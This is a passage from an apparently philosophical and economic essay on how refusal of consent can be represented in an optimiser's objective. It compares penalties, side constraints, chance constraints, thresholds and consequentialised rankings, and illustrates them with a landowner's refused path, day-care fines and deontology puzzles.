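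The planner might follow Stigler and leave the men's gratification out of the sum, but this doesn't always help. In a second version of the model, neither person knows the other's w or m, and some women do reject proposals and risk punishment. If the reward is large enough, the women who benefit from accepting gain more in total than all the other women lose, and a planner who counts only the women's payoffs also chooses a penalty of zero.

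Das Chaudhury and colleagues propose a different objective, built on the probability of each kind of interaction. If the woman ends up worse off than if the man had made no proposal, they classify the interaction as non-consensual, even though she said yes. One of their objectives is

C = α × (probability that both gain) − (probability that someone ends up worse off),

where α is at most 1. A low α expresses doubt about whether a yes given to someone more powerful is a real yes. This planner compares each person's payoff only with that person's own starting point, so she needs no common scale for his pleasure and her distress. With α = 1 and the numbers above, her best penalty is 2.67. It rises in proportion to G, so she doubles the penalty for men whose gratification is twice as great. For the welfare maximiser, high enough gratification is a reason not to punish at all.

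This improves on the welfare sum because it treats a yes obtained by threats as defective. But it infers consent from payoffs. A built the path in B's absence and left £800 on her doorstep. That would benefit them both, so a planner with a positive α would approve of it. In the version where the two people know each other's circumstances, no woman ever says no, since a man who expects a refusal doesn't ask. The planner also still makes trade-offs, since with α = 1, one more interaction that benefits both parties exactly offsets one more non-consensual interaction. Das Chaudhury and colleagues say that their conditions don't capture the full complexity of consent.

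### Does a penalty become a price?

Some philosophers object to the penalty term however large it is. Migotti (2024), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, argues that penalties are not prices, and that the two are not equivalent in practice just because both attach costs to actions. Someone who buys a train ticket is allowed to travel, whereas someone who pays a fine for travelling without one has still done something forbidden. The expression 10 − 4 − k does not represent this difference, since it is the same whether k is a fare or a fine. Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill attribute a view similar to Migotti's to legal philosophers generally, who hold that norms impose obligations and cannot be reduced to incentives.

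An economist can reply that the distinction is harmless unless it affects what people do. The best-known evidence that it does is Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with the children whose parents were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of week 5, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late, and the other four did not. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and less than the 15 to 20 shekels a babysitter charged per hour. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

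| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled in the centres that introduced the fine, and stayed high after they removed it. Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations and say that their data cannot decide between them. One is that parents may at first have feared something serious, such as the centre excluding their child, because their contract did not specify what would happen if they were late. They may then have taken the fine to mean that 10 shekels was the worst they had to expect, and still believed this after it was removed. Another possibility is that the centres moved from one stable pattern to another. A teacher who is already waiting for one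 child loses little by waiting for a second, so when many parents are late, each parent has less reason to hurry.

The explanation that gave the article its title is about social norms. Parents may first have seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they should not abuse, and later as a service they could buy. To explain why lateness stayed high, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They find some support for the general idea in another experiment, where students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who were paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those who were told nothing about payment for answers.

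The penalty changed what a refusal means only if the explanation from norms is right. If the parents were instead learning about the risks, they had been treating lateness as a cost all along and found that the cost was lower than they had feared. The study is also an imperfect model of refusal, because waiting with late children was part of the teachers' job. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

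If the norm explanation is right, a modeller cannot add k and assume that everything else stays the same. Suppose A's respect for B's refusal takes 8 off the path's score. The score is then 10 − 4 − 8 = −2, and he stays off the field. If a fine of 5 replaces that respect, the score becomes 10 − 4 − 5 = 1, and he builds. Legislators face this problem because the people they penalise may already have other motives for heeding a refusal. It would not arise for an optimiser that took account of refusals only through the penalty.

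Later evidence is mixed. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid participants in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants could break it without paying anything, some had to pay the partner a small sum, and some had to pay a sum proportional to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but payments made socially minded participants less likely to do the task and selfish ones more likely. Socially minded participants complied more when the money went to the experimenter instead of the partner, so that it could not be seen as compensation.

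Other experiments also suggest that where the money goes matters. In *Compensation and Incentives to Breach*, people were more willing to abandon a cooperative arrangement for a better deal when the other party would receive compensation. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) compared fines and damages of equal size, and found that people took less care to prevent accidents under the fines when the revenue went to a good cause. In each of these studies, people seem to have felt freer to do harm when their payment would benefit someone. If so, A is most likely to feel that he has bought B's permission when the penalty is damages paid to her.

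### Holdouts and harms nobody can be asked about

The case for pricing refusal is much stronger when many people must agree. Calabresi and Melamed imagine Guidacres, a tract divided into 1,000 equal plots, each with its own owner. The 100,000 people of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each to have a park there, or $10 million in all. Each owner values his plot at $8,000, or $8 million in all, so a sale at $9,000 a plot would leave everyone better off. But each owner knows that the town needs every plot, and may hold out for far more than $9,000 to capture some of the $2 million surplus. If enough owners hold out, the total price passes $10 million and the park isn't built. Under a liability rule, the town pays each owner an amount set by a public body, so owners gain nothing by holding out.

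Bargaining would often fail even if nobody bluffed. If each of the 1,000 owners independently had a 99.5 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be about 0.7 per cent, so giving everyone a veto would block nearly every park.

But the example assumes that every owner has a reservation price of $8,000. One of them might be like the landowner who would refuse any sum, and the town cannot tell her from a bluffer by their answers. Compensation leaves the bluffer no worse off, but the other owner loses something she would not have sold at any price. Pricing refusals here means accepting that some sincere ones will be overridden to allow projects that could not otherwise happen.

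Accidents raise a different difficulty, because the victims have not refused anything. A driver does not know whom he might injure, so to get their consent he would have to bargain in advance with everyone he might hit. If the law required this, hardly anyone could drive. An infinite penalty would have the same effect, since every journey carries some risk. Finite damages let people drive and give them a reason to slow down. Pollution is similar when a factory has 10,000 neighbours. Buying permission from all of them would be too expensive, so courts often let the factory run and make it pay for the harm.

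Calabresi and Melamed do not extend this argument to thieves. A thief knows what he will take and from whom, so he could have made an offer. They see no efficiency reason to allow a deliberate taking where bargaining is feasible. A is in the thief's position, because there is one field with one owner, and he has already asked her.

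## Can refusal be a constraint instead?

A constraint removes every option that B refuses and lets A maximise over the rest, whereas a penalty only makes a refused option less attractive. In the original example, if B refuses, A must stay off the field whether the path would bring him 10, 20 or 2,000. A penalty of 7 failed to stop him when the stakes rose. If B agrees, the path becomes available again, but her consent adds nothing to its original score, and A builds it only if that score is above zero.

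### Side constraints

Robert Nozick gave this structure its best-known defence in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On his view, people may pursue any goal, but only through acts that do not violate anyone's rights. He contrasted such side constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights", whose goal is to minimise the total amount of rights violation. Suppose a crime has enraged a mob, which will attack many people unless the authorities punish a man they know to be innocent. A utilitarian about rights would punish him, because one violation is better than many, but a side constraint against punishing the innocent forbids it.

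The same contrast arises with refusals. Suppose five of A's neighbours are about to lay paths against the wishes of five other landowners, and A can stop them only by driving across B's field, which she has refused to allow. A utilitarian about rights would drive, because that overrides one person's refusal and prevents five others from being overridden. An optimiser that subtracts k for every overriding, whoever commits it, would also drive, since it loses k by driving and 5k by staying at home. A side constraint removes driving across the field from A's options, so he doesn't weigh one overriding against five.

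The constraint therefore has to apply to what A himself does. If the modeller wrote "nobody overrides anybody's refusal", A would have no options left, because somebody overrides a refusal whatever he does. Counting how many refusals A overrides over his whole life would not be right either. Tarsney points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, don't usually let a person tell one lie now to avoid telling five equally bad lies later.

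### Why not override one refusal to prevent five?

Nozick based side constraints on an idea he took from Kant, that nobody may be "used for the achieving of other ends without their consent". Portmore quotes the passage in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* and separates two ideas behind it, but he prefers to build such prohibitions into a ranking of outcomes.

One is the separateness of persons. Suppose somebody could spare five people a mild ten-minute headache each by giving Juan a severe one. The five mild headaches might add up to more pain than Juan's, but nobody would feel the total, and none of the five would suffer anything as bad as he would. This is a good reason not to weigh a sum of small gains against one large loss. It is less helpful when five other landowners each stand to suffer exactly what B would, because each of them then has as strong a complaint as she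 does.

The other idea is Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Something with a price can be exchanged for an equivalent, while something with dignity has no equivalent. B's field has a price if she is willing to sell it, but on this view B herself, the person whose permission A needs, has no equivalent. Portmore argues that dignity in this sense requires an absolute constraint, because nobody may trade it away even for more dignity. Protecting the wishes of five landowners would therefore not make up for ignoring the wishes of one, though a critic will ask why not.

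Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, and Samuel Scheffler's work made it prominent. If overriding a refusal is so bad, it seems odd to forbid overriding one when that would prevent more from being overridden. *Duty and Doubt* gives a more familiar case, in which a parent could neglect their own children to ensure that more children were lovingly cared for. Most people would think that wrong, but they may find it hard to say why.

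Frances Kamm answers that constraints express a status people have, which she calls inviolability. A person is inviolable to the extent that others may not do things to her without her consent. If A were permitted to override B's refusal in order to protect five others, anyone's refusal could permissibly be overridden whenever that would protect more people. If A isn't permitted to, all six owners have the higher status, including the five whose neighbours go on to wrong them. However, the five then lack another status, that of people whom others must protect from being wronged, so Kamm needs a reason to think that inviolability matters more. Portmore also notes that inviolability comes in degrees. A person whom nobody may kill even in self-defence would be more inviolable than people actually are, and few would think that an improvement.

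Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, thinks the paradox comes from treating a constraint as a ban on certain states of affairs. If what matters is that refusals are not overridden, it is strange to care so much about which ones A overrides. But "do not cross without permission" is a rule about how to act, and it need not rest on any view about which states of affairs are bad. On one version of this idea, B is entitled to demand that A stay off her field, and the other owners are entitled to demand the same of their own neighbours. A violates none of these demands by staying at home. This explains how A can avoid wrongdoing while five people suffer it, but it doesn't show that avoiding wrongdoing should matter more to him than protecting them.

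Joe Carlsmith raises a different objection in *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*. Maria is driving to hospital and will die if she doesn't get there soon. In one version, she passes Wilfred, who is injured and will die unless she stops. In another, he is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can get past only by running him over. It seems that she may drive on in the first case but not in the second, even though she will die if she stops. But Wilfred dies in both cases if she drives on. Carlsmith argues that Wilfred has no reason to prefer being left to die to being killed, and asks why Maria should give up her life for a difference that doesn't matter to him. Replying that Wilfred cares about being wronged doesn't help, because the question is whether killing him is a greater wrong. Carlsmith suspects that a similar worry makes the paradox of deontology troubling, since the five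 victims have the same interests as the one.

Consent passes Carlsmith's test more easily than the difference between killing and letting die does. B has an interest in deciding who uses her field, so she has reason to care whether A crosses with her permission. That interest doesn't presuppose that crossing would wrong her, so appealing to it isn't circular. But the five other owners have the same interest in their own fields. The interest can explain why refusals matter without explaining why A must respect B's refusal when doing so is worse for the other five.

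Carlsmith objects to views on which such distinctions matter in themselves, but he accepts that there may be strong practical reasons for upholding them. One such reason is that B can see whether A has crossed her field but can't easily check his claim that he was preventing five other trespasses. If people could override a refusal whenever they believed that doing so would prevent more trespasses, a refusal would give little protection against anyone who was mistaken or lying. This is a good reason for a firm rule, but it doesn't apply when everyone can verify the facts.

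### How close an optimiser will go

Laufer and colleagues warn that a constraint can be a weak way to represent a value, because it doesn't rank the options it allows, and the option that scores best on the objective often only just satisfies it. If a city requires a developer to include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats in a new tower, the most profitable plan will probably include exactly that number.

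Suppose B agrees to a path but refuses to have it within 50 metres of her house. The closer it runs to the house, the shorter A's walk and the more it disturbs her. At a distance of d metres, let it benefit A by 12 − 0.04d and harm B by 6 − 0.02d. The total is 6 − 0.02d, which falls as the path moves away, so without her refusal the optimiser would build at her door. With it, the problem is

maximise 6 − 0.02d, subject to d ≥ 50,

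and the answer is exactly 50 metres. If she had said 30, the answer would have been 30. A considerate neighbour might guess that B would not be happy with 50.1 metres either, but the optimiser uses her refusal only to locate the boundary. There is also no room for error. If A's measurements are as likely to be too long as too short, a path that he measures at 50 metres has about an even chance of being too close.

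The same thing happens when the options differ in kind. If B refuses a path and the modeller deletes only that option, A may lay stepping stones along the same route, which give him nearly everything he wanted. B never refused the stepping stones because nobody asked her about them. A better constraint removes every option that would wrong B unless she has agreed to it, so A would need her consent to the stepping stones too. Even then, he could build a viewing platform on his own land, just outside her hedge. That might not violate any of her rights, but it would defeat much of the purpose of her refusal. The constraint gives A no reason to stay further away than he must, but the modeller can discourage the platform by including B's loss of privacy in the objective.

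### When nobody is sure who refused

A constraint is harder to apply when A doesn't know what B said. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, made this problem the basis of an objection to absolute prohibitions. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three ways to respond, none of which he thinks works. A could avoid any act with the slightest chance of overriding a refusal, but then he could do almost nothing, as with an infinite penalty. He could avoid only acts that are certain to override one, but since he is hardly ever certain, the constraint would hardly ever apply. Or he could set a limit, such as 5 per cent, and keep an option x in the feasible set only if

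Pr(x overrides a refusal) ≤ 0.05.

Refusal can be written as what engineers call a chance constraint, which limits the probability of overriding it. An optimiser treats any risk within the limit as acceptable, so if the limit is 5 per cent, it will run a 5 per cent risk instead of a 1 per cent risk for a tiny gain.

Suppose A wants to cross two fields, and there is an independent 4 per cent chance that each owner has refused. The rule allows each crossing on its own. But the chance that at least one owner has refused is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 per cent, so the rule forbids the two crossings if A treats them as one act. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if A may do each of two things whether or not he does the other, he may do both.

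Smith and Jackson's example, which Tarsney describes, has higher stakes. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. The theory requires shooting a skier who is trying to kill, but absolutely forbids shooting one who is innocent. If the chance that each skier is innocent is just below the limit for shooting, the marksman should shoot each one, yet apparently should not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is above the limit.

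Tarsney replies that deontologists should judge each choice separately. If each shot is permissible, then so are both, and the combined risk is irrelevant. He extends this to a marksman who could hit both skiers with a single bullet, because the marksman still makes a decision about each skier, even if he carries out both with one movement. But if a single bullet is the only way to hit either skier, there is only one choice, its risk is above the limit, and the marksman must let twenty people die. Similarly, A could cross both fields if he were free to stop after the first, but could not sign a contract that committed him to crossing both or neither. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive. It is also inconvenient for a modeller, because whether a plan counts as one choice or several often depends on how the modeller happened to write it down.

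Tarsney argues that an absolutist has to accept something equally awkward. It seems permissible to run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten. If so, it seems permissible to do this a thousand times for different groups of ten, although somebody innocent will almost certainly die. It shouldn't matter whether the agent presses a thousand buttons or one button with the same effect. But from there it is a short step to killing ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000, which an absolutist must reject. Tarsney thinks the least bad option is to reject the step from a thousand choices to a single choice.

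A could instead add up his risks and stop when the total reaches 5 per cent. Huemer shows that if criminal courts did this, millions of trials would take the total far above the limit, even if they convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of it. If each juror had a separate allowance, a juror who had already convicted someone whose guilt was in doubt would need stronger evidence the next time. Similarly, A's first 4 per cent crossing would use up most of his allowance, and he might have to forgo the second for a reason unrelated to its owner.

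A more promising version limits the risk to each person. Each of the two owners has a 4 per cent chance of being overridden, so A may cross both fields. But suppose 25 owners have all refused, and A draws lots to decide whose land to build on. Each owner's risk is still 4 per cent, which is within the limit, although A is certain to override somebody. Huemer gives a more extreme example with a limit of 10 per cent. A soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by launching a missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The rule forbids the shot and permits the missile. This seems a decisive objection to this version, since being chosen by lot is no consolation to a person whose refusal A then ignores.

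The limit also needs a justification, since it is hard to see why 5.1 per cent should be strictly forbidden if 4.9 per cent is acceptable. Tarsney derives a limit from the idea that one shouldn't choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. Suppose he might have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house, but would rather go to a game. Keeping a promise is better than any ordinary pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Let p be the probability that he promised.

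| Chance of doing at least this well | Painting | Going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 − p |
| 20 | p | 1 − p |
| Keeping a promise | p | 0 |

When p is at least one half, painting is at least as good on every row, so he should paint. This limit is principled but high. Few people would want a surgeon to operate if there were a 49 per cent chance that the patient had refused. Tarsney says that the limit can be much lower when the agent is also uncertain about other things that affect the value of the options.

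Huemer's own solution is to give the prohibition a finite weight and multiply it by the probability of a violation. This removes all the puzzles about bundling, but it is the expected penalty kq again and no longer a constraint, because a large enough gain would outweigh even a certain refusal.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, tries to keep the multiplication without this result. One of his proposals limits how much good consequences can count when they compete with doing right. Suppose overriding a refusal counts as −1,000, and benefits, however large, never count for more than 50. A then never overrides a refusal that he knows about, and never accepts more than a 5 per cent risk of overriding one, or 1 per cent if the benefit counts as 10. Lee-Stronach defends the ceiling on the Kantian ground that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong. He recognises that it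 needs defending, since it is not obvious why a benefit to one person should count for less because others benefit too. In this example the ceiling also brings bundling back, because a hundred crossings, each with a 0.5 per cent risk and a benefit of 10, would pass one at a time but fail together, with an expected penalty of 500 against benefits of at most 50.

A limit can also vary with the stakes, an idea Nozick considered. Portmore, following Kamm, describes a "specified" constraint that forbids taking a chance n of murdering someone unless doing so saves at least n × 1,000 lives. If spinning a wheel had a 50 per cent chance of killing a bystander, the constraint would forbid it if it saved 499 people but permit it if it saved 500. At n = 1, the constraint permits murdering someone for certain to save 1,000 lives. In such cases it gives the same answers as a penalty equal to the value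 of 1,000 lives.

Tenenbaum denies that deontologists need to multiply by probabilities. He imagines someone driving a truck across farmland where children often play out of the driver's sight. This is wrong if the driver only wants to sell his wheat, but it may be required if he is carrying food to people in a famine and the children are almost certainly elsewhere. These judgements show that probability matters, but not that it must be multiplied by anything. Tenenbaum thinks that risk changes what the driver is doing, so different rules apply. Similarly, crossing a field against a known refusal and crossing one whose owner has probably agreed could be different kinds of act. This is closer to how people ordinarily think about permission than any of the formulas, but a modeller would still have to specify the boundary between the two kinds of act.

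### When everyone has a veto

Even if A knows everyone's answer, a constraint can rule out every option. When B refuses, A can still stay off the field, because he needs nobody's permission for that. But suppose a river is about to flood a village, and a council can divert it onto B's field or C's field, or do nothing. B and C each refuse to have the water, and the villagers refuse to be left to the flood. If all these people have a veto, the feasible set is empty. An optimiser then can't select any option, though the water will still flood one of the fields or the village.

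The council could give people a veto over what it does to them, but not over what it fails to prevent. Doing nothing would then remain feasible, and the village would flood. The problem would have a solution again, but that solution relies on the distinction between doing and allowing that Carlsmith attacks, and the villagers might well ask why that distinction should determine whose homes are lost.

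The constraint could instead count only reasonable refusals. On Portmore's account, using someone as a mere means is wrong only if she hasn't consented and can reasonably refuse to consent. Juan can reasonably refuse a severe headache that would spare others mild ones, but not one that would save several people from being killed. By a similar test, B could not reasonably refuse to lose a crop if the villagers would otherwise die, so the council could flood her field. This test compares one person's loss with another's without adding losses up, so it respects the separateness of persons. But it also makes the force of B's refusal depend on what other people stand to lose, so her refusal is much weaker than a veto.

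Threshold deontology is a more general compromise, in which a constraint holds until enough is at stake. Nozick avoided the question of whether his side constraints would survive a catastrophe. Portmore mentions the view that morality gives no guidance in such cases, but that wouldn't help a council deciding whether to divert a river. A threshold would help. Suppose the council may act against a refusal whenever the net gain is above 500. Saving the village would easily pass, and A's path, with a net gain of 6, would fall far short.

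With a threshold, B's refusal is no longer final. Portmore classes threshold deontology with the views that weigh one end against another, not with side constraints. In a simple choice between building a path and leaving the field alone, a threshold of 500 gives exactly the same answers as a penalty of 500. The two can still differ in the case of the five neighbours. A planner who subtracts a penalty for every overridden refusal would cross B's field to prevent five other refusals from being overridden, but a threshold deontologist need not count that prevention as part of the gain and can still decline to cross.

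A threshold also has to be set somewhere, and 500 is hard to justify over 490. Adding up gains to reach it creates another problem. If a path across B's field would save 5,100 walkers a few minutes each, worth 0.1 to each walker, the total gain is 510, or 506 after subtracting her loss of 4. The path then goes ahead without her consent, even though no walker gains anything close to what she loses. A threshold deontologist can avoid this by counting only gains that are large for each recipient, but must then say how large.

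## Can a suitable ranking of outcomes reproduce any rule about consent?

Some philosophers think B's refusal can be part of A's objective, rather than a separate constraint, provided that A ranks outcomes by more than gains and losses. They restate a rule, such as "do not cross B's field without her consent", as an instruction to bring about the best outcome, and they rank outcomes so that the best one is always one the rule permits. They call this consequentialising, because the result is a form of consequentialism, the view that an act is right when no alternative has a better outcome. If it works for every rule about consent, an optimiser could follow any of them without separate constraints.

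### Building the ranking

A path across B's field damages the same crops whether or not she agreed to it, so a ranking based only on effects cannot distinguish the two cases. A ranking can distinguish them if it counts the act itself as part of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that philosophers now usually take an outcome to include everything that would be the case if the agent acted, including whether he broke a promise. "Path with consent" and "path against refusal" are then different outcomes. The entry also gives a general method, the Footian Procedure, named after the philosopher Philippa Foot. For each choice, the procedure ranks the outcome of every act that the rule permits above the outcome of every act that the rule forbids. If the rule treats some permitted acts as better than others, the procedure ranks their outcomes in the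 same order.

When B refuses, the rule requires A to leave the field alone, so "no path" must rank above "path against refusal". When she agrees, the rule lets him build or not, so "path with consent" must tie with "no path". Scoring the tied outcomes 1 and "path against refusal" 0 satisfies both conditions. An optimiser using these scores never builds against a refusal, however much the path is worth.

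The tie between "path with consent" and "no path" matters because B's consent doesn't oblige A to build. If "path with consent" scored 6 and "no path" scored 0, a maximiser would have to build whenever B agreed. But the tie doesn't show that the path benefits A. Some consequentialists keep that information by using two rankings. In the philosopher Ted Sider's version, an act is permissible unless some alternative scores higher both on everyone's total welfare and on the welfare of everyone except the agent. Suppose "path against refusal" comes last on both. If B agrees, building the path scores higher on total welfare (6 to 0), but leaving the field alone scores higher on other people's welfare (0 to −4), so A may do either.

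This fails if the path is worth only 3 to A. The total is then −1, so leaving the field alone comes first in both rankings, and the theory forbids a path that B has agreed to. A variant that Portmore calls Schefflerian utilitarianism counts the agent's own welfare ten times in the first ranking. The path then scores 30 − 4 = 26 and is permissible again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the factor of ten seems arbitrary.

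### Whose overriding, and when

In a harder case, A could drive across B's field against her refusal and so stop five neighbours from overriding five refusals. If the ranking counts only how many refusals are overridden, one is better than five, so A should drive. To forbid this, A's ranking must put "the neighbours override five refusals and A overrides none" above "A overrides one and the neighbours override none".

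Each neighbour needs a different ranking. Suppose one of them could prevent A from overriding a refusal by overriding another himself. The rule would forbid that too, so his ranking must treat his own overriding as worse than A's. A bystander would have no reason to share either ranking, and would presumably prefer one overridden refusal to five. Such rankings are agent-relative, meaning the order of the outcomes depends on who is choosing. Their defenders say that people bear a special responsibility for what they do themselves. The philosopher Jamie Dreier compares this with parents, who may each reasonably prefer the safety of their own children.

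Dougherty (2013) argues in *Agent-neutral deontology* that deontologists can do without agent-relative principles. One way is to say that everybody should regard an overriding committed to prevent other overridings as worse than several ordinary ones. Even a bystander should then hope that A stays at home, and so should the five owners whom A would rescue. Portmore finds such a ranking deeply implausible.

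The ranking may also have to depend on the time. Suppose that A will override five refusals next week unless he overrides B's today. If he ranks outcomes by how many refusals he himself overrides, he should override B's. A strict side constraint forbids this. To reproduce the constraint, the ranking he uses at any time must give special importance to what he does at that time. His objective therefore changes, and next week he will wish that he had overridden B's refusal.

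In many such cases, time-relative rankings are unnecessary. If next week's acts are still up to A, his best plan is to override nobody on either occasion, and Portmore thinks he should start on that plan today even if he would not finish it. Portmore also discusses Joe, who has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house and can't keep all three promises. Joe should break his promise to Mark if that lets him keep the other two, but not so that another man, David, can keep promises to Bill and Frank. This suggests a ranking that is relative to the agent but not to the time. The example is weaker evidence about refusals, because A can usually respect every refusal at once by staying away, whereas Joe has to break at least one promise.

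Frances Kamm offers an apparent counterexample. A man has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a sixth and lays the body over it. If he should minimise his own killings, he should shoot, but it seems clear that he may not. Portmore replies that the man should minimise how often he treats people as mere means, not how many deaths he causes. He has already treated the five that way by planting the bomb, and shooting would add a sixth.

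### What one ranking cannot reproduce

If such devices were always available, consequentialism would be compatible with every moral theory and would rule out nothing. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that it does rule some out. He represents a moral theory as a function that takes an agent and a finite set of possible worlds to choose from, and returns the worlds that the agent may choose. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that, in every choice, the permissible worlds are those at the top. Brown shows that this is equivalent to three conditions:

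- **Agent neutrality.** What is permissible does not depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas.** Every choice includes at least one permissible option.
- **Dominance.** If x is permissible and y is not in one choice, y is never permissible in any other choice that includes x.

The rule about B's field violates agent neutrality. Suppose that in one world A overrides a refusal and his neighbour doesn't, while in a second world the neighbour does and A doesn't. The rule requires A to choose the second world and his neighbour to choose the first. A natural reply is to rank pairs of worlds and agents, so that A's pairs can be ordered differently from his neighbour's. But no choice depends on how one of A's pairs compares with one of his neighbour's, so many rankings of the pairs fit the theory equally well. Brown concludes that the theory gives each agent something different to maximise,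 rather than a single good that they all should maximise. He also admits that his argument assumes that A and his neighbour can face a choice between the same two worlds. If people could only face choices that were realistic for them, their choices might not overlap in this way, and agent neutrality might exclude nothing.

Part of this dispute is about words. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, defines consequentialism as ranking options from a neutral perspective, which rules out agent-relative rankings. Nathan Robert Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, holds that even agent-neutral value is logically consistent with constraints on what each agent does. The dispute matters less to a modeller, who can give A his own objective. But she can't then treat that objective as a measure of how good the world is, or meaningfully add it to his neighbour's.

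The condition on dilemmas matters in the flood case, where B, C and the villagers all refuse the floodwater. If overriding a refusal is always wrong, every option the council has is wrong. A complete ranking of three options always has at least one at the top, so it can't reproduce this verdict. One proposal is to make the ranking cyclic, so that flooding B's field is worse than flooding C's, flooding C's is worse than flooding the village, and flooding the village is worse than flooding B's. Each option is then worse than another, but this leaves an optimiser with no best option to choose.

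Brown also considers leaving the options unranked against each other. He argues that this doesn't produce a dilemma, because an option counts as one of the best if no other option is better. A guide who promises to show a visitor one of Britain's most impressive sights can keep his word by showing them Salisbury Cathedral, provided no sight is more impressive, even if the cathedral can't be ranked against Stonehenge. Brown finds moral dilemmas implausible, so he doesn't mind that consequentialism excludes them.

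Dominance excludes theories on which an option need only be good enough. Suppose an option is permissible if it produces at least 80 per cent as much welfare as the best alternative. When the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so A may choose 100 but not 80. When they are worth 100, 80 and 60, the cut-off is 80, so A may choose either 100 or 80. Sider's theory also violates dominance, because it uses two rankings to keep B's consent from obliging A to act on it, and so it falls outside Brown's definition.

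### Choices that depend on the menu

Even one person's consent can violate dominance. Suppose A could route the path 30, 60 or 90 metres from B's house, and prefers closer routes because they shorten his walk. B doesn't want him to take the most intrusive route available, so she agrees to any except the closest of those available.

| Routes available | Routes B permits | A's choice |
|---|---|---|
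| 30, 60 and 90 metres | 60 and 90 | 60 |
| 60 and 90 metres (a landslip has blocked the closest) | 90 | 90 |

A's choices violate contraction consistency, which requires that an option chosen from a larger menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. No ranking of the three routes fits both rows, because A chooses 60 metres over 90 in the first and 90 over 60 in the second. Yet A is only doing what B asked. The economist Amartya Sen made the same point in 1993 with the example of a polite guest who won't take the last apple from a basket but would take that apple if there were another.

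Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gives two reasons why the act of choosing can matter to someone who maximises. People may care about the process, including who does the choosing, and they may have to choose before they have finished comparing the options. He thinks maximising behaviour, suitably defined, can accommodate both. The modeller can easily adjust for A by distinguishing the 60-metre route when a closer one exists from the same route when it is the closest. When a closer route exists, she gives the 60-metre route a score of 2 and the 90-metre route a score of 1. She gives whichever route is closest a score of 0. A now maximises the score in both rows.

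Including the whole menu in the description of each outcome makes it possible to represent any behaviour as maximisation. No outcome then appears on two menus, so the modeller can score each menu's outcomes separately. A man who respected B's wishes on long menus and ignored them on short ones would also count as a perfect maximiser, and we could not infer from this how he treats her.

To avoid this, the modeller has to limit which differences count. B's request gives A a reason to care whether a route is the closest, but A has no reason to care whether the surveyor listed it first. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, build such a limit into the representation. They represent a moral theory by specifying which properties of the options matter in each context and how those properties matter. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing their approach, gives the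 example of a biscuit that it would be impolite to take. The impoliteness depends on the context as well as the biscuit, so the model has to separate the option from the context.

A's choice depends on whether a route is the closest available and how far it is from the house. He avoids the closest route and takes the next closest. This account could turn out to be false, because it predicts that if the surveyor finds a fourth route 20 metres from the house, A will move to the 30-metre route, which he previously avoided. The version with a separate score for every menu can't predict what he will choose from a new menu until someone has seen him choose from it.

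### Portmore's Kantsequentialism

Portmore wants more than a ranking that gives the right answers. He thinks that a ranking can be based on respect for persons, and calls the resulting theory Kantsequentialism. Its central idea is that agents should not treat people as mere means. On his definition, a doctor treats a patient as a mere means if three things are true:

1. He acts towards her for the sake of some end, intending the presence, participation or destruction of some aspect of her to contribute to it.
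2. She has not freely consented to this in light of all the relevant information.
3. She can reasonably refuse to consent.

She can reasonably refuse if she threatens nobody and her strongest personal reason against the treatment is at least as strong as anyone else's strongest reason for it. This is why Juan could refuse a severe headache that would spare others mild ones.

Portmore claims that persons are owed respect because they can set and pursue their own ends. From this he derives a duty to adopt the end of not treating them as mere means, and he gives that end priority over most others. On his view, an act is permissible if the agent has no alternative whose prospect (its possible outcomes and their probabilities) they ought to prefer. Because the priority isn't absolute, Portmore would allow a person to commit a murder if it were the only way to prevent hundreds of murders by other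 people, or dozens by that same person.

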